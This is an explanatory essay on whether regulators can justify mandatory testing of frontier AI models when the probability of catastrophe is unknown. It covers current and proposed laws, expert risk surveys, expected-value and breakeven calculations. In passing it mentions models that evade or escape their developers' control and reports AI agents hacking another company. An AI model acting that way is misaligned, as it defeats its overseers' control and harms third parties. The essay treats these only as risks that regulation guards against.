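# Justifying mandatory testing of AI systems when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

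## The choice a regulator faces and what is unknown

A testing mandate is a legal duty to test an AI system, or to let others test it, for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release. Testers check, for example, whether the system gives practical help with building a biological weapon, can break into computer networks, or tends to evade its developer's control. Legislators aim such duties at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which only a few companies can afford to build. Only some mandates include a power to block the release.

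Testing costs money and delays useful products, but it may catch a system that would have caused a catastrophe. Regulators of medicines and aircraft routinely make similar trade-offs, and they have decades of trial results and accident records to work from. AI regulators have nothing comparable for the events they fear most. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Nobody can therefore count past AI catastrophes to estimate how often they occur. Regulators have to choose without that estimate, because leaving testing optional is also a choice.

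### Three kinds of mandate

The mildest kind is a duty to test and report. The developer runs the tests, publishes the results or files them with an agency, and may then release the system whatever the results. Any protection is indirect. Managers may hesitate to put an alarming result on record, and customers, insurers and prosecutors may read it.

The argument for requiring developers to let outsiders test their systems is that developers have commercial reasons to stop looking before they find a problem. How much outside evaluators help depends on who they are and who pays them, and American legislators disagree about both. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

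Approval before release goes furthest. The system stays off the market until an authority agrees to let it out.

Several bills instead give officials an emergency power to halt a model. An approval requirement also lets the government block a model, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must persuade the authority that the system is safe enough. With only an emergency power, officials must show that the system is dangerous. If nobody can establish the probability of catastrophe, whoever carries the burden will tend to lose, so a model that an approval requirement would keep off the market could be released under an emergency power alone.

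### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires some testing. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and must assess and reduce the dangers they find. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can obtain access to a model and evaluate it, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before release.

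American states have mostly chosen disclosure and audits. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and contain dangers, and to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer. California may go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set the baseline standards, that companies undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

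On paper, the federal government relies on developers' consent. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly bars reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Practice may be stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, and describes approval before release as in effect the administration's current approach.

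Hashim and his co-authors compare three bills that would replace this arrangement with a statute. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Private organisations would do the testing. Under the July version, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes, a new under-secretary of commerce would license them. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also relies on private verifiers but requires approval before a model can be released, so it amounts to a licensing law.

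The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before public release and before internal use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals but identify delay as its main weakness. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months.

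Gottheimer's own bill, the American AI Security Act, is narrower. He and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release, and the agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That protects developers from indefinite delay, but the models that evaluators find hardest to understand are also the most likely to reach the deadline without a finished review.

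Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also wrote a draft bill, which *Politico* obtained and published in October. Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could then act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By 30 November its chief executive, Dario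 Amodei, was calling for independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

None of these federal texts is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

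### Thresholds of harm without a probability

Legislators have been fairly precise about how bad a catastrophe must be. According to Baker Botts's summary, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and near danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The wording mirrors California's existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog summary of the *Politico* story.

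They have been much vaguer about how likely it must be. "Foreseeable" has no number attached, and neither does the trigger in the FRONTIER Act. That bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order on finding that a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The EU's AI Act rightly defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not set a probability at which a model becomes unacceptable.

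Suppose one model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $2 billion of damage and another has a 1-in-3 chance of causing the same damage. Their expected losses (probability multiplied by damage) are $200,000 and about $670 million. Yet both harms exceed the $1 billion threshold, and a lawyer could plausibly argue that both are foreseeable. The threshold also doesn't distinguish a loss of $1.1 billion from a loss of $1 trillion.

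A regulator cannot infer the probability of catastrophe from the rules on who must test. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Anthropic's policy framework, on which its draft builds, would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. Thresholds like these are very useful because an official can check them, but they measure computing power and money, not how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

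One can reasonably defend leaving the probability out of a statute. Aviation regulators can tell aircraft makers that a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, because engineers know how often valves and sensors fail and can combine the rates. Nobody has such failure rates for frontier models. If a statute required a probability below 1%, each developer would have a reason to produce a calculation showing 0.9%, and no court could say what was wrong with it. If the statute instead used a word like "imminent", an official would have to judge the probability without guidance from the statute.

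### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight complained in 1921 that people use the word "risk" for two different things, only one of which they can measure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) adapts his distinction for regulators in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under Knightian uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities. Under ignorance, they cannot complete the list. The term "deep uncertainty" can cover both Knightian uncertainty and ignorance.

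Knightian uncertainty comes in degrees. Sunstein calls it bounded when people know only that a probability lies within some range, such as 10% to 20%, and pure when they cannot give even a range. A range of 1.99% to 2% is practically ordinary risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is about as unhelpful to a regulator as no range at all.

A standard view in economics holds that Knightian uncertainty does not exist, because anyone who has to act can name the odds at which they would bet, and those odds are their probability. Sunstein replies with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be pressed to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, he argues, but no one would act on it. The example is a good argument against letting every elicited probability guide a decision. It applies less clearly to AI, because a regulator deciding about next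 month's model has much more evidence than someone forecasting Norwegian politics a thousand years ahead.

Sunstein offers AI only as a possible case of a risk whose probability is unknown. But it fits the reasons he gives for not knowing a probability: an event may be novel, it may arise from parts of a system that interact unpredictably, or it may depend on too many factors to trace. Each frontier model is new, and its testers cannot reproduce the mix of users, software and other AI systems it will interact with.

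AP reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That is a judgement about the whole future of the technology, and a regulator cannot derive from it the chance that one particular model causes a catastrophe this year. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. The comparison conveys the stakes but understates the uncertainty, because a player with one bullet in six chambers knows the odds. John Maynard Keynes, who drew a distinction close to Knight's, used casino roulette as an example of something that is not uncertain.

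For a single model and a listed type of harm, bounded Knightian uncertainty seems the best description. A probability of 50% for the next release would be hard to defend, given how many frontier models have come out without a catastrophe. One in a trillion would be about as hard to defend after last summer, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. The range between those extremes is wide, and reasonable people will dispute its bounds. The bounds are only as reliable as the evidence for them, and a long run of safe releases is weaker evidence about the next model the more that model differs from its predecessors.

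Part of the problem is closer to ignorance, because there may be routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. The draft statutes list harms that people have already identified, and evaluators mostly test for the same ones. Both the tests and the legal definition could miss a catastrophe that happened some other way.

### An invented example

A simple case with invented figures makes it possible to compare decision rules. One system is due for release, and the regulator considers a single year.

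- The benefit of a system that causes no catastrophe is B = $20 billion.
- The loss in a catastrophe is L = $1 trillion, after subtracting any good the system does first.
- Testing and delay cost C = $2 billion.
- The detection rate is r = 20%. This is the share of systems that would cause a catastrophe which the test catches and the regulator then stops.
- The false-alarm rate is 1%, meaning that the regulator wrongly stops one harmless system in a hundred.
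- The probability p that the system causes a catastrophe, if released without a test, lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5%.

The uncertainty about p is bounded. The regulator has reasons for the two ends of the range but none for favouring any point between them.

Most of the cost C comes from delay. If the benefit builds up evenly over the year and a delay destroys part of it, a 30-day review like the one in the American AI Security Act costs about $1.6 billion, which leaves some $0.4 billion for the testing. The extra 30 days the bill allows would push the total well above $3 billion.

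The detection rate is low partly because a test can miss dangerous behaviour, and partly because the regulator may not stop a system that the test catches. If a test catches 40% of catastrophic systems and the regulator stops half of those, r = 20%. The value of r therefore depends on the kind of mandate. If developers are only required to test and report, r could be close to zero unless they voluntarily hold back dangerous systems.

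Fixing L at $1 trillion imposes a loss cap, the largest loss an analysis allows a catastrophe to have. The cap keeps the calculations manageable, but it isn't clear that some of the outcomes people fear from AI, including human extinction, can be valued below it.

The regulator can impose no mandate, impose one, or forbid the release altogether. The outcomes, in billions of dollars, are these:

| | No mandate | Mandate, system released | Mandate, system stopped | Release forbidden |
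|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless system | +20 | +18 (99% of cases) | −2 (1% of cases) | 0 |
| Catastrophic system | −1,000 | −1,002 (80% of cases) | −2 (20% of cases) | 0 |

Weighting the rows by 1 − p and p gives an expected value of 20(1 − p) − 1,000p without a mandate and 17.8(1 − p) − 802p with one. Under the mandate, harmless systems yield an average of 17.8 after subtracting the cost of the test and the benefit lost when a few are wrongly stopped, while catastrophic systems cause an average loss of 802. The mandate has the higher expected value when the expected catastrophe losses it prevents, rpL, exceed the cost C plus the expected benefit lost to false alarms.

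At p = 0.1%, the expected value is about $19.0 billion without the mandate and $17.0 billion with it, so testing lowers it by $2 billion. At p = 5%, the figures are −$31.0 billion and −$23.2 billion. Testing then raises the expected value by almost $8 billion, but forbidding the release would be better still.

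## Using best-guess probabilities

The most direct way to deal with an unknown probability is to estimate it. The regulator puts the best available guess at p into the expected-value formula and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Economists call such a guess a subjective probability because it measures how strongly someone believes an event will happen, rather than how often similar events have happened.

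### Why state a number

Any choice a regulator makes will make more sense at some probabilities of catastrophe than at others. In the running example, the mandate has a higher expected value than no mandate when p is above about 1.1%. A regulator who accepts the other figures but decides against the mandate is acting as if p were below that, even if nobody has stated a probability.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea a mathematical form in 1954. He proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways (for instance, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C), the person chooses as if they assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility. The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected Knight's distinction. Sunstein quotes his view that "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable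 event".

If deciding whether to require testing implies a probability anyway, it seems better to write that probability down. Critics can then challenge it, and the regulator can revise it when new evidence arrives. An agency that used 0.1% for one model and 5% for a very similar one would have to explain the difference, which it could avoid much more easily if it had only called one model's danger "imminent" and the other's not.

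None of this makes the number correct. Savage's conditions concern how a person's choices fit together, and a regulator who believes in 0.1% can meet them as well as one who believes in 5%. In the running example they would choose different policies. Expected values are in billions of dollars:

| p | No mandate | Mandate | Release forbidden | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +17.0 | 0 | No mandate |
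| 1% | +9.8 | +9.6 | 0 | No mandate, narrowly |
| 5% | −31.0 | −23.2 | 0 | Forbid the release |

At 1%, the mandate loses by only $0.2 billion. If testing and delay cost $1.8 billion instead of $2 billion, the two options would be level. (The expected values in the table exist only because the example caps the loss.)

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group invited 19,874 researchers by email,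 about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis.

The Forecasting Research Institute puts more precisely defined questions to a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests). It surveyed them in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. One question was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Panel members answered it for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

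| Source | Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | 655 AI researchers | The same | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | No date | 10% |
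| Portfolio, on the 2024 round | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
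| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts / superforecasters / public | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% / 70% / 35% |

In the 2023 answers, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was 10%, while the median for extinction from AI advances in general was 5%. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording and had no settled probability in mind. The estimated dates are similarly inconsistent. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of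 all occupations becoming automatable only by 2098.

Experts and superforecasters have disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. In a forecasting tournament whose results the institute released in July 2023, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. But for the smaller disaster in the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts did. Superforecasters therefore seem more doubtful that a serious accident would grow into a global catastrophe, rather than more relaxed about AI in general.

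Debate has done little to narrow such gaps. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people concerned about AI and sceptics discussed their reasons, but their forecasts of existential catastrophe remained about 20 percentage points apart. The researchers looked for nearer-term questions whose answers might bring the groups together. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

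The choice of panel matters as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They gave each of 18 AI risks, out of 24, a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, such as over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be about 85%. The median answers of the institute's 2026 panel imply only about a 15% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The 18 risks surely overlap, which would lower the 85%, but that figure also uses a far higher death threshold, a million rather than 50.

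Individual experts' estimates vary even more. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Field found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. That may explain some of the disagreement, but a regulator can't determine from it which estimate to use.

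### From a survey answer to the probability of one release

The probability p concerns one system in one year, and none of these estimates measures it. Most of the survey questions concern all AI systems, over decades or with no date, and outcomes much worse than a $1 trillion loss.

In September, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. If ten frontier systems come out each year and share the risk equally, each carries about 0.1%. But a catastrophe could cost $1 trillion without killing everyone. If such catastrophes are five times as likely as extinction, and almost all the risk comes from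 the one system under review, p is about 5%.

So the same headline estimate can imply a value of p at either end of the range, depending on assumptions that the survey respondents never considered. A regulator who wants to use expert judgement should ask experts about the release itself. Their answers might be no more accurate, but they would be direct estimates of p.

### The mean and the median

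Suppose the regulator does this, and five experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. At the median of 1%, the mandate's costs exceed its expected benefits by $0.2 billion, but at the mean of 1.72%, its expected benefits exceed its costs by about $1.2 billion. So the regulator could cite the same five answers to defend either policy.

Real surveys show the same gap between the mean and the median, but a larger one. In the 2023 round, answers to the question about AI advances in general had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the 2024 round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A minority of very high answers raises the mean without changing the median.

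The mean is the right starting point for an expected-value calculation. If the regulator thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the mandate's expected value is the average of the expected values calculated from each expert's p. Because the formula is linear in p, that average equals the value calculated from the mean p. The median doesn't reflect how high the highest answers are, although most of the expected loss comes from them.

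The median protects against careless or wild answers. If the fifth expert had said 50% instead of 5%, the mean would rise to almost 11% and the regulator would forbid the release because of one answer. But the median discounts well-argued extreme answers as much as careless ones, so a regulator who distrusts an answer should instead give it less weight and explain why.

### Two analyses that spend on the strength of such numbers

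In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit methods that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They count only American lives and give no special weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

The calculation starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% per century or, at a constant rate, 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

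Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, still well above the cost. Under their preferred assumptions, which include a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

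They argue that rough estimates are good enough because the risks often only have to exceed some low value. That is a fair defence of Ord's figures but a weaker one of the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, because their cautious calculation no longer favours the package if the reduction is below about 0.06 points. They support the 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement about what policies achieve, and surveys of how dangerous AI is provide little help with it. The result for the package also provides little evidence about AI in particular, since they allot at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance and much of the rest to pandemic defence.

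In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of national income a purely selfish population would give up to reduce this risk. He starts from the value American agencies place on a life, which is around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

In his baseline, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

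The result depends heavily on the probability. Jones derives an approximate condition for spending anything at all, with two factors whose product must exceed 1:

- The value of the lives at stake is the removable half of the 1% risk, multiplied by the value of a remaining life. After ageing and discounting, that value is about 120 years of income, so the factor is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6.
- The effectiveness of spending is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, multiplied by the ten years available: 0.5 × 10 = 5.

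The product is 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is nothing. The best amount rises to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, and to 23.2% if it is 2%. A government that cannot say whether the risk is 0.1% or 2% therefore cannot tell from this model whether to spend nothing or almost a quarter of GDP.

Jones tries to deal with this by running the model 10 million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%. The best spending level averages 8.1% of GDP, though it is zero in a third of the runs. When he raises the upper limit of the risk to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. These averages need careful interpretation because the model finds the best spending for a known risk in each run, whereas a real government has to pick one level without knowing which run's assumptions are correct.

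Neither analysis estimates what a testing mandate would achieve, but they make a strong case that a small probability of a very large loss can justify large spending, provided it works.

### Whether an elicited number is fit to act on

Sunstein uses two examples to support Elster's warning against acting on every elicited probability. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know how dangerous the road is. Sunstein also imagines an urn with 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A person's bet on drawing blue is no evidence of what is in the urn.

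Sunstein then asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. People who rely on frequencies cannot answer, and he doubts that Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives, have any better basis for an answer.

A Bayesian can accept almost all of this. A bet on the urn isn't meant to reveal its contents, but the person still has to take it or refuse it, and someone with no reason to favour either colour can sensibly treat the chances as even. The regulator likewise has to decide about the mandate. Elster's warning is a reason to check carefully where a number came from, but discarding the number doesn't give the regulator a better guide. Sunstein concedes that regulators rarely face pure Knightian uncertainty, and suggests that they may be able to assign probabilities to the probabilities. A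 Bayesian would then take the weighted average, which is again a single probability.

But the average depends on how the regulator spreads probability over the possible values of p. Even odds are natural for the urn because nothing distinguishes blue from green, whereas the range from 0.1% to 5% has no such symmetry. If the regulator treats every value in the range as equally likely, the average is 2.55% and the best choice is to forbid the release. If the regulator instead treats every doubling as equally likely, so that p is as likely to lie between 0.5% and 1% as between 1% and 2%, the average is about 1.25% and the mandate is narrowly the best choice. Both spreads express ignorance about where in the range p lies. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely, and in this case he is right.

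Much of the dispute over whether Knightian uncertainty exists is about words. Sunstein means that no objective probability is available, Friedman means that people act as if they had subjective ones, and both can be true of the same regulator. Their real disagreement is about how much a regulator should rely on the subjective number, which depends on whether other defensible numbers would lead to the same decision. If every reasonable estimate of p favoured the mandate, the choice among them would hardly matter. But in the running example, a regulator who settles on 1% rejects the mandate and a colleague who settles on 1.25% imposes it, and no evidence now available could show which of them is wrong.

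## Breakeven analysis

A regulator who cannot defend any single value of p can use breakeven analysis to find how high p would have to be for the mandate to pay for itself. The regulator still needs figures for the cost of testing, the detection rate and the size of the loss, but then only has to judge whether p is above or below that threshold.

### The formula

A mandate prevents expected losses of rpL and costs C. Leaving out false alarms, it pays when

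rpL > C.

Dividing both sides by rL gives the breakeven probability:

p* = C / (rL).

In the running example, C is $2 billion and rL is 20% of $1 trillion, or $200 billion, so p* is 1%. (The earlier figure of 1.1% also counts the benefits lost to false alarms.)

Doubling the cost doubles the breakeven probability, while doubling the detection rate or the loss halves it. If reviewers took the extra 30 days that the American AI Security Act allows, C would rise to about $3.6 billion and p* to about 1.8%. The next table keeps C at $2 billion and varies the detection rate and the loss. For scale, it also converts each loss into an equivalent number of deaths, at $10 million per death.

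| Loss L | Equivalent in deaths | p* if r = 2% | p* if r = 20% | p* if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1,000 | Impossible | 100% | 40% |
| $100 billion | 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.4% |
| $10 trillion | 1 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| $100 trillion | 10 million | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.004% |

The breakeven probability depends heavily on the choice of loss cap. With a detection rate of 20%, a loss of $100 trillion lowers it to 0.01%. With a loss of $1 trillion, cutting the detection rate to 2% raises the breakeven probability to 10%. If the loss is below $10 billion, testing at a detection rate of 20% cannot break even at any probability, because it would prevent less than $2 billion of damage on average even if the catastrophe were certain.

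A catastrophe that only just passed the $1 billion statutory threshold would give a breakeven probability of 1,000%. At p = 1%, a regulator could justify spending at most $2 million to prevent it. A legislator who supports a $2 billion test on cost-benefit grounds must therefore have in mind catastrophes far larger than the smallest ones the law covers.

A regulator can solve the same equation for any of the other unknowns. One who is fairly sure of p but doubts the test can calculate the lowest detection rate worth paying for, C / (pL). At p = 5%, a test that stops 4% of catastrophic systems would be worth its cost. At p = 0.1%, the required rate is 200%, so even a perfect test would cost more than it saved.

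### A second breakeven point

The formula compares the mandate only with having no mandate. The regulator in the running example can also forbid the release, which is worth zero, so the mandate is the best choice only if its own expected value is above zero. Leaving out false alarms, that requires

p < (B − C) / (B + (1 − r)L).

With the example's figures, this upper breakeven point is 18 / 820, or about 2.2%. So testing is the best of the three options only when p is between about 1% and 2.2%. Below that range, the regulator does better to allow release without testing, and above it, the regulator does better to forbid release.

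A larger catastrophe lowers both limits almost in proportion. If L is $100 trillion, testing is best when the probability of catastrophe is between 0.01% and about 0.022%. Higher stakes greatly strengthen the case against doing nothing, but they favor a ban even more than testing. A better test widens the range. At a detection rate of 50%, testing is best from 0.4% to about 3.5%.

If the detection rate falls below about C / B, which is 10% here, the range disappears. With r at 2%, the mandate beats doing nothing only when p is above 10%, but a regulator who believed p was even 2% should ban the release. A government that has ruled out a ban can ignore the upper limit. Any other government that relies on p* alone may require a weak test for a system it should have banned.

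### The official basis in the United States

American agencies have used breakeven analysis for years. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules in Circular A-4. The version in force dates from 2003. OMB issued a replacement in November 2023 but rescinded it and restored the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025).

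The 2003 circular recommends a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when a rule has important benefits that an agency cannot express in money. The analysis finds how small those benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. The calculation has the same form for a testing mandate, although the main unknown is the probability of catastrophe rather than the value of a benefit.

The circular would probably require an agency to do more than a breakeven analysis. For rules whose annual effects exceed $1 billion, it requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty, and it suggests surveying experts to obtain the probability distributions. Testing a single system costs $2 billion in the running example, so a federal mandate on that scale would exceed the threshold. The agency would then have to try to estimate the probability of catastrophe, even though it had turned to breakeven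 analysis because it lacked such an estimate. If Congress required the tests by law, the agency would still have to write the analysis, but the result could not override the law.

The 2023 draft encouraged agencies to consider whether a catastrophic risk would impose costs on future generations. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, wanted OMB to also make clear that even very unlikely catastrophes count among a rule's important effects. OMB has since withdrawn the whole revision.

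*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the fullest defence of the method. From 2009 to 2012 Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and he thought agencies were using breakeven analysis without much discipline. He advises an agency to look first for an upper or lower bound on the benefits. In his example, a property company does not know what its new flats will rent for. It does know that the investment is profitable if they rent for more than $800 a month and that less desirable flats nearby rent for $900, so it can go ahead without forecasting the rent.

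When an agency has no bound, Sunstein suggests comparing the benefit with something that already has an official value, such as a statistical life. If that fails too, the agency can offer what he calls a conditional justification, which states the assumptions under which the rule would be worth its cost.

AI regulators can estimate L, the loss from a catastrophe, by comparing it with pandemics and financial crises, whose costs economists have estimated. They can't estimate p, the probability of catastrophe, in the same way, because they would need a less dangerous AI system with a known rate of catastrophe, and no such system exists.

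### Three security rules

Counter-terrorism agencies have faced a similar problem, because large attacks are rare and past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. Sunstein collected their breakeven calculations in an appendix. The table below shows three of them alongside the running example. The last column is the cost divided by the loss, or, for cargo screening, one divided by 2.6.

| Rule | Cost | Loss in one attack | The rule must prevent | Required cut in probability |
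|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard, electronic readers for transport workers' identity cards (proposed 2013) | $26.5 million a year | $3.47 billion | One attack every 130.9 years | 0.76 points a year |
| Department of Homeland Security, controls on sales of ammonium nitrate (proposed 2011) | $95.5 million a year | $1.35 billion | One attack every 14.1 years | 7.1 points a year |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA), screening of air cargo (2009) | $1.9 billion in total | An airliner, its cargo and everyone on board | One attack every 2.6 years | About 38 points a year |
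| Testing mandate in the running example | $2 billion per system | $1 trillion | One catastrophe per 500 systems | 0.2 points per system |

The loss figures came from specific scenarios. For ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into explosives, the department used the 1995 bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City. It valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each and added other direct costs, such as replacing the building. The TSA used four hypothetical cases in which a bomb in the cargo hold destroyed an aircraft.

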